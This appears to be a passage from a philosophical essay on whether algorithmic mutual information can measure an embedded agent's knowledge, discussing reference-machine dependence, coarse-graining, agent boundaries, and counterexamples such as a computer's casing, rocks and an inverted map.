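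So the prior hasn't gone. Sterkenburg (2026) makes this point in *Solomonoff induction* with an equivalence theorem for a close relative of m, the prior Solomonoff proposed for predicting sequences. One way to build such a prior is to feed coin tosses to a universal machine. Another is to list every probability rule that a computation can approximate from below, give each a positive weight, and average them. Both methods produce exactly the same class of priors, so choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights.

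"Prior-free" can still mean that nobody has to supply a distribution for this particular container. The investigator can choose the machine before hearing of the container and use it for every other object as well. The universal prior also never excludes anything that a computable prior allows, because if a program of length K(P) computes a distribution P, then m(x) is at least 2^(−K(P)) P(x), up to a constant factor. The investigator who was sure that the object was in box 5 gave the other boxes a probability of zero, which no universal prior does. Any two universal priors also agree to within a constant factor for all strings, whereas two ordinary priors can disagree by any factor.

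### Twelve gibibytes

Ebtekar and Hutter estimate how large the constant could be in practice, because their entropy for individual physical states depends on the reference machine. They imagine two computers so different that an interpreter for either one on the other takes 12 GiB even after compression, far more than any practical interpreter they know of. That is 12 × 2³³ bits, or about 10¹¹. One bit is 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, the unit physicists usually use for entropy, so the two computers would agree on the entropy of every system to within 10⁻¹² J/K.

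A physicist can ignore an error of 10¹¹ bits. A gram of water at room temperature has an entropy of about 4 joules per kelvin, or 4 × 10²³ bits, so the error is about one part in four trillion.

An agent's knowledge can be far smaller than this constant. Suppose a robot's memory records which of 1,000 boxes an object is in. That fact is about 10 bits of information, and the disagreement that Ebtekar and Hutter allow is ten billion times larger. Since I(x:y) can shift by three times the length of the interpreter, the robot would need to record the positions of about 30 billion objects before its knowledge was as large as the possible error, and a small robot may never record that much.

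The 12 GiB figure is deliberately pessimistic, and two sensibly designed machines could have much shorter interpreters. But even a 1,000-bit interpreter allows an error of 3,000 bits, enough to specify the positions of 300 objects. The measure is therefore unreliable for one object in one box at any realistic interpreter length.

These are upper limits, and two machines might agree much more closely about a particular pair of strings, but the theorem can't be used to determine when they will. An investigator who gets a score of 10 bits on one machine can't tell from the score alone whether it is due to the memory or the machine.

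### Building in a favourite string

Müller shows how strongly the prior can depend on the choice of machine. If a string s records the results of a million coin tosses, then on an ordinary universal machine s almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, and its prior weight is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input is a single 0. If its input starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 placed in front. But on this machine s has a complexity of 1 bit and a prior weight of at least one half.

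This machine also gives odd values of mutual information. Suppose the world is s and the agent's memory is a perfect copy. On the ordinary machine, I(s:s) is about a million bits. On Müller's machine, each copy takes 1 bit to describe, but the pair still takes about a million, because the machine can print its stored string but can't use it in a longer calculation. I(s:s) is then 1 + 1 − 1,000,001, or about minus a million. Mutual information can fall below zero by at most a constant, but on this machine that constant is about a million.

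A slightly different design lets an investigator choose the result. Programs that start with 1 run as usual, and programs that start with 0 run with a stored string as extra input. The table gives I(a:w) for a random 1,000-bit world w, first when the agent's state a is a copy of w and then when a is an unrelated random string. XOR marks the positions where two strings differ.

| String stored in the machine | a is a copy of w | a is unrelated to w |
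|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| The first half of w | 500 | 0 |
| All of w | 0 | 0 |
| a XOR w | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Storing w in the machine removes the copy's score, just as fixing the object in box 5 did with Shannon's measure. Storing a XOR w instead makes the unrelated string score as highly as the perfect copy. Neither a nor w alone becomes easier to print, but a program given either one can now compute the other, so printing both takes 1,000 bits instead of 2,000.

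All of these machines satisfy the invariance theorem. An ordinary machine needs about 1,000 extra bits to simulate one with a 1,000-bit string inside it, so the theorem allows complexity to change by that much. Someone inspecting the machine's design would probably notice a stored string of 1,000 bits. But specifying which of 1,000 boxes holds an object takes only 10 bits, and a bias of that size could get into a machine by accident, for example through the way it writes numbers.

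Sterkenburg explains why the theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. If two machines are fixed first, the complexity per bit on one approaches the complexity per bit on the other as the strings get longer. But if the string is fixed first and someone then picks the machines, the difference between the two complexities can be "literally anything". The second case applies to anyone investigating one container at one moment.

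### Conclusions that don't depend on the machine

Algorithmic information theorists normally deal with the dependence on the choice of computer by proving only results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies the same rule to a theory of physics based on algorithmic probability, accepting only predictions that don't depend on the machine. Several kinds of claim about an agent's knowledge also hold for every universal machine.

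The long-run growth rate of knowledge depends little on the choice of computer. Suppose a robot records the positions of 1,000 new objects every day, each in one of 1,000 boxes, and so gains about 10,000 bits a day. If the interpreters between two machines take a million bits, the robot's total can differ by up to 3 million bits depending on which machine is used. After ten years the total is about 36.5 million bits, and the average daily gain differs by at most about 800 bits between the machines. This difference keeps shrinking as the record gets longer. A growth rate therefore suits Flint's original question, which was whether knowledge is accumulating.

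Very large amounts of knowledge also depend little on the choice of machine. If a memory scores 10¹⁵ bits on one machine, it scores nearly the same on any machine within 12 GiB of it.

The ranking of two agents also survives a change of machine if the gap between their scores is wide enough. When two memories of the same world are compared on one machine, K(w) appears in both scores and cancels. Four complexities remain, each of which can change by at most c, so changing the machine can alter the gap by at most 4c. With Thompson's formula, the limit is 2c. If one agent leads another by more than the limit, it leads on both machines, but a smaller lead might be reversed.

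In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) accept that the choice of machine is a problem for short strings. They suggest putting existing knowledge, which could be as much as all of science, in front of the string. The combined string is then long, so predictions about what comes next depend little on the machine.

That is useful for prediction but less so for measuring knowledge, because facts already in the background would no longer count, as with Shannon's measure. A vacuum cleaner's textbook model of human psychology would score close to zero.

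### When the differences don't wash out

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the same problem for prediction. A string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one. After a run of zeros, the first machine favours another zero and the second favours a one. The standard reply is that the choice of machine only matters in the short run, because the predictions converge with more data. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which they never converge.

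Even this reassurance fails for an agent whose actions determine what data it gets. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that picks actions by their expected reward under a universal prior. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a "dogmatic" prior that can make AIXI follow it. This prior gives great weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy ends all future reward. As long as the policy's expected future reward doesn't get too close to zero, AIXI never departs from it, and so never discovers that departing wouldn't have ended its reward. Another prior in the paper makes AIXI indifferent between all actions when its lifetime is finite.

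Leike and Hutter also examine Legg–Hutter intelligence, a score that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If the score uses a different universal prior from AIXI's, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, and any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the highest.

The bad priors are as contrived as Müller's machine. They show that a universal machine can mislead an agent, but not that ordinary machines would. They also bear less directly on knowledge than on action, because measuring I(a:w) doesn't change what the agent does or sees. But the intelligence score, like a knowledge score for a small agent, can produce almost any ranking unless the choice of machine is restricted.

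### The search for a natural machine

If one machine were clearly the right one, the constants would no longer be arbitrary. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem on his list, and probably the hardest. He also suggests the more modest aim of listing several properties that a good machine should have and showing that at least one machine has them all.

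Müller tried to weight universal computers by how easily other computers can imitate them. His computer with the built-in string can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate it. Perhaps unnatural computers are generally the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller therefore defined a random walk that starts at any universal computer. After reading one bit, that computer behaves like some computer, perhaps a different one, and the walk moves there if the new computer is universal. If both 0 and 1 lead to universal computers, a coin toss chooses the bit. If the share of time the walk spends at each computer approached a fixed value in the long run, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging over all computers with these weights would then give a prior that didn't depend on any particular computer.

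The shares don't settle to long-run values, because the walk may never return to where it began. Müller showed this by building an endless chain of universal computers in which the first passes to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. A walk that enters the chain stays in it for ever with a probability of about 0.29. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, since each computer in it mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

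Restricting the walk to a smaller set of computers can work, for example if every computer in the set starts imitating one particular universal computer whenever it reads a certain word. But someone has to choose the word and the universal computer. Müller also proved that no such set is unique, because applying any computable permutation of strings to everything the computers print gives another set that works equally well.

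He interprets the swap as renaming the things that the strings describe, as when two physicists record the same gas in different data formats. He concludes from this that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. The theorems cover only his random walk, and the wider conclusion is an argument by analogy, though a strong one. An opponent might allow only simple renamings, but would then need a machine to measure how simple a renaming is.

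Averaging over machines with weights chosen by hand doesn't avoid the problem either, because it replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies mixtures in which every universal machine gets some positive weight, as a model of learning from a set of examples. He proves that every such mixture is the ordinary universal prior of some single machine. The converse also holds, so averaging leaves the class of priors unchanged.

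### Small machines and physical ones

Another approach is to pick a machine so small that nothing can be hidden in it, such as John Tromp's well-known binary lambda calculus. Its programs are strings of bits that only define functions, apply them and refer to variables, and an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, is a few hundred bits long. There are few machines this small, so if the investigator picks one before looking at the agent, the machine is very unlikely to contain a long string that matches the agent's memory.

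There are still many small designs, and which ones count as small depends on the language used to describe them. Interpreters of a few hundred bits also allow far too much error when the fact in question is worth 10 bits.

A simple machine is also biased. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns Legg–Hutter intelligence into a practical test, notes that there is no canonical universal machine. A simple one would favour small mathematical and logical problems, because short programs produce them. The paper suggests that a more complex machine, if used, should resemble the structure of the real world. The choice of machine also affects what counts as knowledge. The regularities of streets and faces take many bits to describe on a simple machine, so an agent gets credit for learning them, but if the machine has them built in, the agent gets credit only for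 whatever else it has learned.

Ebtekar and Hutter appeal to physics, picturing a microscopic control head that moves along endless tapes, as in Turing's original model of a computer. Because the head is small, its design can hold little data, so the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. They hope to make this argument rigorous in future work.

The argument excludes a head with a million random bits inside it, but it is much weaker against small biases. A head with 20 internal states that reads and writes only 0s and 1s has 40 combinations of state and symbol. For each combination, the designer chooses one of 20 next states, one of two symbols to write and one of two directions to move. These choices take about 250 bits to specify, which is more than enough to encode a 10-bit preference.

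Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, goes further and takes the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This would replace an arbitrary computer with the laws of physics, but someone would still have to decide which physical events count as producing the message. Özkural also reports that Solomonoff found an objective universal machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff thought a subjective element was both necessary and desirable in the theory.

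### Starting from what is accessible

Ebtekar and colleagues come close to Solomonoff's view in their September 2026 paper. They give up on an absolute notion of simplicity because any distribution can pass for a preference for simplicity if one designs a code that gives likely strings short code words. They ask instead how accessible a piece of information is to someone, given what that person already knows or can look up. Someone who has to receive every word of *Hamlet* needs a long message. A one-line command is enough for someone with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who has memorised the play.

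They call a universal computer together with a store of background data an "information vantage point". The computer should be a minimal one that everyone can agree on and that is accessible from physics. In the chemistry from which life began, for instance, the accessible computations were simple ones that arose more often than others as molecules rearranged at random. People who prefer other computers can put interpreters for them in their store of data, so that a program needs only a pointer to the right interpreter.

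This makes the constant much smaller, but a pointer to one of 1,000 stored interpreters still takes about 10 bits, the same number needed to say which of the 1,000 boxes holds the object. The paper also only outlines the physical choice of computer and doesn't derive a particular machine from the laws of physics.

Prediction benefits from a prior that depends on the vantage point, since a predictor should use everything it has. Measuring an agent's knowledge is different, because the investigator has to decide whose data, if any, to put in the store. If the store contains the agent's own memory, the agent scores zero because its memory adds nothing. If it contains the owner's data, the figure depends on who the owner is. If it is empty, everything the agent has learned counts, but the figure depends on the bare computer. An owner can then rely on the figure only when it is much larger than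 the length of the interpreters between the computers that people might reasonably have chosen.

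## Who decides where the agent ends and how its state is written down?

Even if everyone agrees on a reference machine, the formula K(w) − K(w|a) applies to two strings, and the shipping container holds only matter. An investigator must decide which part of that matter is the agent. Someone must also divide the possible physical states into cells that each count as one state, and choose how small the cells are. Physicists call this division a coarse-graining. Someone must then give each cell a name made of 0s and 1s.

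### Naming the cells

The choice of how to write down the agent's state causes the least trouble. If one investigator writes a memory's bits from left to right and another from right to left, a short program turns either string into the other. Converting in either direction can raise the score by at most about the length of that program, so the two scores differ by no more than that. This bound stays constant as the memory grows.

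The constant can still be large. A random table that replaces each byte (8 bits) with another takes about 1,700 bits to specify, which could far exceed the score of a small memory. A table that renames whole memory states instead of single bytes has no such limit. It can rename the memory's present state to any string, including the one that describes the world, so a blank memory can get a perfect score.

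A related theorem in *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) shows that the class of universal priors stays the same if we recode all strings with a computable one-to-one rule that keeps the order in which bits arrive. Müller compares this to general relativity, where physicists may use almost any coordinates. But the theorem only covers translation from strings to strings. Müller would also like the original step, from an observer's state to a string, to be computable, but admits to having no idea what that means. So the theorem shows that sensible encodings give the same class of priors without showing which encodings are sensible. In practice, physicists write positions and momenta as ordinary numbers, which is uncontroversial.

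### The size of the cells

In classical physics, recording the world's state more precisely can increase K(w) without limit. Suppose the world consists of 1,000 objects, each somewhere along its own one-metre track. If each track is divided into cells a millimetre wide, each position takes about 10 bits. Every further decimal digit adds about 3.3 bits per object, and there is no limit to the number of digits.

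How smaller cells affect the agent's score depends on the agent. If its memory stores each position to the nearest millimetre, it has about 10,000 bits of information about the world. Smaller cells add as much to K(w|a) as to K(w), so the score doesn't change. If the memory is instead made of 1,000 pointers, each rigidly fixed to one of the objects, every new digit of an object's position is also a digit of its pointer's position. Recording one more digit for every object then raises the mutual information by about 3,300 bits, again without limit. In a real container, heat would stop this growth, because below some scale the pointers and the objects jitter independently.

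A commenter under Flint's post, duck_master, applied the same point to a rock near the Earth. A quantum description of the rock includes faint traces of human affairs, left by photons that bounced off the planet, while a macroscopic description includes only its rough chemistry and larger fractures. duck_master accepted that the two descriptions contain different knowledge. An investigator who wants a single figure for the rock's knowledge therefore has to choose a scale first.

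Even when the cell size is fixed, someone must decide where the grid lines go. If a million beads in a row each tremble slightly around a grid line, which side of its line each bead is on at a given moment is effectively random, so describing the row takes about a million bits. If the grid moves by half a cell, every bead sits in the middle of a cell and a very short program describes them all. Renaming the old cells could not have done this, because a bead's old cell doesn't determine its new one.

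### Gács's correction

In 1994 Péter Gács proposed a measure of physical entropy that allows for cells of different sizes. Ebtekar and Hutter build their thermodynamics on it. The algorithmic entropy of a cell x is

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x)

where π(x) is the cell's volume in phase space, the space whose points give the position and momentum of every particle. The first term counts the bits needed to name the cell. The second counts the further bits needed to locate a state inside it, down to some unit of volume.

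The two terms balance. Take a cell with a 20-bit name and a volume of 2^100 units, so that its entropy is 20 + 100 = 120 bits. If we cut it into 2^30 equal parts, a typical part has a name 30 bits longer and a volume of 2^70 units, so its entropy is 50 + 70 = 120 bits again. A few parts have unusually short names and so a lower entropy, but they are as rare as strings that compress well.

Wojciech Zurek had earlier proposed adding the complexity of a measurement result to the uncertainty remaining after the measurement. This made a system's entropy depend on what someone had measured. Gács fixes the cells in advance, so his definition requires no measurement. When the cells record only quantities such as temperature, pressure and chemical composition, their names are short. Even a hundred such quantities, each to a dozen figures, take only a few thousand bits, so the volume term dominates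 and S(x) is close to Boltzmann's traditional entropy. When all the cells are equally small, the volume term is the same for each and S(x) is in effect K(x).

Cells defined by quantities such as temperature and pressure can be useless for describing an agent. A full memory chip and a blank one may have the same temperature and pressure, which would put them in the same cell. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore give every setting of a computer's memory its own cell.

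Gács's correction stabilises entropy but not mutual information. The volume of a joint cell for agent and world is the product of the two separate volumes, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs, and the volume terms cancel in S(a) + S(w) − S(a,w). This leaves I(a:w), which depends on the cell size as much as before. With the rigid pointers, S(a) and S(w) hardly change as the cells shrink, but S(a,w) falls by about 3,300 bits for every extra digit.

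### Cells whose past doesn't matter

Ebtekar and Hutter also require the coarse-graining to be Markovian. Once we know the present cell, earlier cells must add no information about the future. The chance of moving to another cell must equal the share of the present cell's volume that the laws of motion carry there. A grid that records a rolling ball's position but not its velocity is not Markovian, because the previous cell helps predict which way the ball will go.

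Their version of the second law of thermodynamics depends on the requirement. The exact laws of motion are deterministic and reversible, so at full precision no information appears or disappears. Entropy can rise appreciably only if the cells leave out details that later affect which cell comes next, and those details behave like fresh random numbers.

To show that this is possible, Ebtekar and Hutter simplify a toy system called a multibaker map. Its full state is a visible position and an endless row of hidden coins. At each step, the row shifts by one place, and the coin that arrives at the reading point moves the position left or right. Nothing random happens after the start, and anyone who knew the full state could run the system backwards. But each coin affects the position only once, so if the coins start out random, someone who sees only the position sees a random walk, which is exactly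 Markovian.

The requirement excludes the grid that leaves out the ball's velocity, but many other coarse-grainings of the toy system pass, so it doesn't fix the precision. Suppose each cell also records the next 50 coins. Each step uses up one coin and brings a new one into view, so the past still adds nothing, and the name of a typical cell is now 50 bits longer. Recording the next 5,000 coins would also pass. At the other extreme, a single cell that contains every possible state is also Markovian, since the system is certain to stay in it, and with that coarse-graining no agent knows anything.

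It also uses probability, because the volume of phase space acts as a distribution over the states within each cell, and the hidden coins must start out random. This is a much weaker assumption than a prior over whole worlds, and physicists make it routinely, but it doesn't follow from the photograph of the container.

A coarse-graining of a real system is unlikely to be exactly Markovian. Ebtekar and Hutter say that characterising when a coarse-graining is approximately Markovian remains an open problem, and that much of the field takes the property for granted. Until someone solves this problem, an investigator must also decide how much dependence on the past to allow.

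### Where the agent stops

The choice of region can also change the score by any amount. A person may remember nothing from the telephone directory in the desk drawer, but if we count the drawer as part of the agent, the agent gains millions of bits about the town. The choice also affects w, because an embedded agent is part of the world. If w includes the agent's own state, a program given a already has that part of w, so I(a:w) is about K(a), the highest score possible, even for a memory full of random bits. To measure knowledge of the surroundings, the investigator must leave the agent out of w, and therefore needs a boundary before calculating anything.

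*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines such a boundary formally. The environment is a collection of cells, such as Conway's Game of Life, that all follow the same local rule and can together carry out any computation. An agent is an automaton, a simple machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state, that runs on a finite set of these cells. The boundary of a region is the set of outside cells that, together with the region itself, determine the region's next state. For a single cell in Life, these are its 8 neighbours, or the 24 cells around it if we want to determine its state two steps ahead.

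Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the automaton's input cells coincide with this boundary for some number of steps, the automaton then behaves like the familiar agent that is separate from its environment. It receives observations, updates its memory and acts on a world it can only partly see. They also use the environment itself as the reference machine, which at least avoids introducing an outside computer.

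But every finite region of such an environment has a boundary in this sense, including an empty patch or half of a working computer. Once someone has picked a region, we can use the definition to find where its inputs come from, but we can't use it to determine which regions are agents.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, tries to get the regions from the dynamics. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, formulated the definitions and proofs under Doubrovinski's direction. The method starts with a region at one time and asks what would happen if its contents were different. A later region counts as its descendant if it meets four conditions:

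- A short program can find it, given the rule and the original surroundings.
- For at least three quarters of the possible changes to the original region, its contents reveal the change to within a few bits.
- Its cells form one connected piece.
- It is nearly as small as any region that meets the other conditions.

One of the paper's examples is a grid in which each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. By step q, the information in any pattern that starts in a square of q by q cells has moved out in four directions, and a change to one of the four regions can no longer reach the others. At every later step whose number is a power of two, each region holds an exact copy of the original. No measure of information could tell these copies apart by their contents alone, but they count as four individuals because changes don't pass between them.

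Another construction poses a harder problem for any definition that looks only at what actually happens. Each cell holds two bits. Under one rule, nothing ever changes. Under the other, the first bit stays where it is and the second moves one cell to the right at every step. If all the second bits start at 0, the two rules produce identical histories, so a complete record of a run wouldn't show which rule produced it. Both histories contain the same two copies of a pattern, and I(a:w) is the same in both, but a change to one copy could reach the other only under the second rule.

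So the boundary depends on which changes count as possible, and Doubrovinski takes as given the cells that can be changed separately. The results still hold if these cells are relabelled computably, but not if the whole grid is recoded arbitrarily, because a history then has no parts and two copies can't be distinguished from one. The method considers regions of every size, so it gives a nested structure of individuals, like biological cells within organisms within colonies, rather than a single list. Doubrovinski proposes to prefer regions that are barely affected by changes just outside them, but has not yet constructed a system in which this picks out anything interesting.

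### Starting from the observer

In *Law without law*, Müller avoids the question by starting with only the observer's state and deriving the boundary between observer and world. The state is a string that grows one bit at a time, and the chance of each new bit is its probability under a universal prior, given all the earlier bits. Müller proves that for any computable statistical law μ, these chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), which favours simple laws. When this happens, a short program that reads random bits generates everything the observer later experiences, and the observer can treat that computation as an external world. A "locator function" maps the state of the computation to the observer's state. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller 2024), a later non-technical account, describes our apparent embedding in an objective world as an approximation.

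One drawback of the reversal is that, in the theory as it stands, observers never forget anything. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) raises another objection, that a string giving the observer's state looks like a description by an outside scientist whom the theory then ignores. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner is in that scientist's position. Müller asks how finely one should scan a brain and where the brain ends, and replies that the theory doesn't require answers. The owner does need them, because the owner has the hardware but not the string that gives the robot's state.

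### Can a rock be read as anything?

Even after we have settled on a region, its cells and their names, we may still need a way to interpret its state. In a comment on Flint's post, Chris Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretive frame, a way of reading it. Leong suggested that one could look for the simplest frame in which a system represents given facts, but added that in practice it matters which frames are present, as when a person tries out codes on a message.

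Hilary Putnam presented an extreme version of this problem in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, where he argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite program that takes no input. A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different physical states. We can pair these with the successive states of any such program and say that each rock state stands for its paired program state, so that under this reading the rock has run the program.

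David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the table covers only what actually happened, whereas a computer running a program would also have followed it from other starting states. A cleverly constructed table can still satisfy this condition, so Chalmers also required that separate parts of the program's state correspond to separate parts of the object.

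Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a different test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose someone says that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable way of translating its motion into moves. Aaronson compares a chess program that consults the waterfall with the best one that doesn't. If consulting the waterfall doesn't make choosing moves any easier, the translation is computing the moves by itself.

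The conditional complexity K(w|a) makes the same comparison, but uses program length instead of computing effort. Any frame that reads a as a description of w is a program that prints w when given a. K(w|a) is therefore the length of Leong's simplest frame, and the agent's score is K(w) minus that length.

Suppose w is a random string of 1,000 bits. If a memory stores w in reverse order, a frame of perhaps 50 bits is enough to read it, and the score is about 950. A rock with no connection to w can also be "read" as w, but only with a frame that contains w itself. That frame is about 1,000 bits long, so the score is zero. Searching through every possible frame rarely raises the rock's score, because there are so few short programs.

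This also partly answers Flint's question about the alien artefact. A short program could turn the artefact's inscriptions into facts about the universe, whereas a program for an ordinary rock would have to contain most of those facts itself. The comparison works if the cells are about the size of the inscribed marks. With cells the size of atoms, the ordinary rock might also hold a good deal of information about physics.

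Leong's point about available frames still applies. An investigator who already has the codebook for a scrambled memory can reasonably treat it as given, but we must then decide again whose background data to allow.

Counting the frame's description length doesn't cover everything Chalmers and Aaronson asked for. K(w|a) doesn't include the frame's running time, as Thompson noticed, and it is the same for a working memory as for one that is stuck at the right value.

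## Does shared information amount to knowledge?

Once an investigator has chosen a reference machine, a region and a set of cells, I(a:w) measures how much information the region shares with the world. But this value might be high for something that nobody would normally say knows anything. Flint rejected Shannon mutual information as a definition of knowledge because of such cases, so they are worth recalculating with the algorithmic measure.

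### The computer's casing

In the shipping container, a camera finds an object and a computer stores its position. Flint pointed out that light from the object also reaches every other surface in its line of sight, including the computer's casing. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the casing gradually acquires an imprint that depends on the object's position. If mutual information is knowledge, the casing may know as much about that position as the computer does.

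Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, replied in a comment that the answer depends on the prior. Varma compared the situation to a one-time pad, a cipher that XORs a message with a random key. Things other than the object's light also affect the casing's atoms. An observer who is uncertain about this background noise can learn little from the imprint, but one who knows the noise can work out the object's position.

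The algorithmic version needs a longer record. Suppose the container holds 100 objects, each in one of 1,000 boxes chosen at random. A string w of about 1,000 bits gives all their positions. The computer's memory holds a copy of w and scores about 1,000. The casing has 1,000 spots, each in one of two microscopic states, and a string n gives these states before the light arrives. The light switches the spots where w has a 1, which leaves the casing in the state c = n XOR w. If n is random and unrelated to w, I(c:w) is about zero.

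This result doesn't require a probability distribution for the noise. But the figure changes if every program receives n as an extra input:

I(c:w|n) = K(c|n) + K(w|n) − K(c,w|n) ≈ 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000

The observer's knowledge of the noise is now represented by the choice of what to condition on. If the programs get no extra input, the casing scores zero. An investigator who photographed the casing beforehand could reasonably supply n as input, and the casing would then score as highly as the computer. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) describes the same pattern. A string that converts each of two random strings into the other can be nearly independent of each one alone, even though the pair determines it completely.

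Varma accepted that photographic film accumulates knowledge for an observer who is more certain about the other factors. Under the algorithmic measure, film differs from the casing because unexposed film is nearly uniform, so n is a very simple string and c is close to a plain copy of w. A blank computer memory works the same way.

However, noise hides a message completely only if there is a fresh random bit for every bit of the message. Suppose the light marks each bit of w on 1,001 separate spots, and 40% of the spots start in the wrong state. The starting states are nearly incompressible, yet a short program that takes a majority vote within each group of spots will almost certainly recover all of w. A wall that has faded around a picture records the picture's outline in much the same way. Both the wall and this casing get a high score, so Flint's objection still applies to them. Another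 commenter expected the casing's information to disappear if the measurements were less precise. That is plausible for marks on single electrons, but anyone can see a patch of unfaded paint.

### Rocks and human affairs

A rock in orbit raises the same problem over a longer period. Photons that have bounced off the Earth keep striking the rock, so Flint concludes that it acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs.

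The algorithmic score depends on how much of the imprint a program can still recover from the rock alone. The rock's atoms were disordered before the light arrived, and heat has jostled them ever since, so a faint mark on a few atoms is likely to be as unreadable as the first casing's. Durable marks that many atoms share still count. Processing adds almost no information, so the rock can't have much more information about human affairs than the light and matter that reached it, but they could have carried a great deal.

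The commenter duck_master, who distinguished the rock's quantum description from its macroscopic one, accepts all of this as knowledge. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. duck_master answered that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent, even though knowledge as a whole can't. The same is true of the measure, since almost any rock contains some information about where it came from but can score zero for the positions of 100 objects in a sealed container. This view is consistent, but it makes knowledge so common that finding some in a robot vacuum cleaner would be unsurprising. Its owner would have to ask what the knowledge was about and how much there was.

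Someone else in the discussion suggested that knowledge should survive small changes in the starting conditions. If a ship's atoms were all slightly to the left, its crew would still draw the same map of a coast, whereas a rock displaced by a few atoms would receive a different imprint. This separates the two cases, but an investigator can't apply the test to a single history, and someone has to decide which small changes to try.

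### Perfect self-knowledge

Flint also wants a definition that covers what a system learns about itself. In his example, a computer uses an electron microscope to build up a circuit diagram of its own processor. The Shannon mutual information between the computer and itself equals the computer's entropy, whether or not it has drawn the diagram, and by the same measure a rock is a perfect map of itself.

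The algorithmic measure has the same fault:

I(a:a) = K(a) + K(a) − K(a,a) = K(a) + O(1)

This holds because a program that prints a needs only a few more bits to print it twice. K(a) can change as the computer works, but the changes don't track what the computer learns about itself. Suppose the processor's circuits take a million bits to describe and the memory starts out blank, so K(a) is about a million. When the diagram is complete, K(a) is still about a million, because a short program can copy the description of the circuits into the memory. If the memory had filled up with a million random bits instead, K(a) would have doubled, and so would the score.

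Comparing the memory with the processor solves this. I(memory:processor) is about zero at the start and about a million when the diagram is complete. It stays near zero if the memory is filled with noise instead. But the investigator must then separate the memory from the rest of the computer, and Flint didn't want to assume anyone could say in advance which part was the memory.

Flint hoped to avoid the problem in a later post, *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's detailed physical states into larger ones, such as the 0s and 1s of a computer, whose changes are predictable without the details. The post measures the information that these larger states share with the detailed ones. A commenter objected that the detailed state already determines the larger state, so their mutual information is only the entropy of the larger state.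 Flint agreed that the layers don't solve the problem of self-knowledge. Switching to program length doesn't help either, because if a short program computes the larger state b from the detailed state a, then I(b:a) is about K(b), whatever b contains.

### A map with every bit flipped

Philosophers usually require knowledge to be true, but I(a:w) can be high even when a is a false description of w. It measures how much shorter a program that prints w can be when it is given a, and a false description can shorten the program as much as a true one.

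Suppose w is a random string of 1,000 bits, each recording whether one plot of ground is land (1) or water (0). The table gives the scores of several maps.

| Map | Plots shown wrongly | I(a:w) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 1,000 |
| Every bit flipped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First half correct, second half flipped | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors at 100 random places | 100 | about 530 |
| Errors at a random half of the places | about 500 | about 0 |

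The map that is wrong everywhere scores far higher than the one that is right about 900 plots, because the measure penalises errors that are hard to describe, regardless of their number. A program can correct the first map just by flipping every bit. To correct the second, it also needs a list of the 100 errors, which takes about 465 bits.

This is useful for some purposes. Bennett and colleagues, who wanted a measure of similarity between pictures, note that a photograph and its negative look alike although they differ at every point. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008) use the same example in *Normalized Information Distance* and explain the likeness by the short description "invert every pixel". A measure of whether a map will help a reader who knows it is inverted should also ignore the inversion.

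But whether the flipped map misleads a captain depends on how the captain uses it. One who took it at face value would run aground, while one who knew about the inversion would be as safe as with the exact copy. An investigator could fix a way of reading the map in advance and count only the plots that are correct under that reading. This would require knowing how the agent interprets its own memory, which Flint's definition was not supposed to assume.

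The definitions based on possible states don't help here. They also don't depend on how a register encodes a fact, and they can't describe a mistaken machine, because everything a machine knows under them is true.

### A dot in the right place

Thompson was willing to count as knowledge a dot that lands in the right place on a map by chance. Most philosophers would not, because they also require that knowledge not be a matter of luck.

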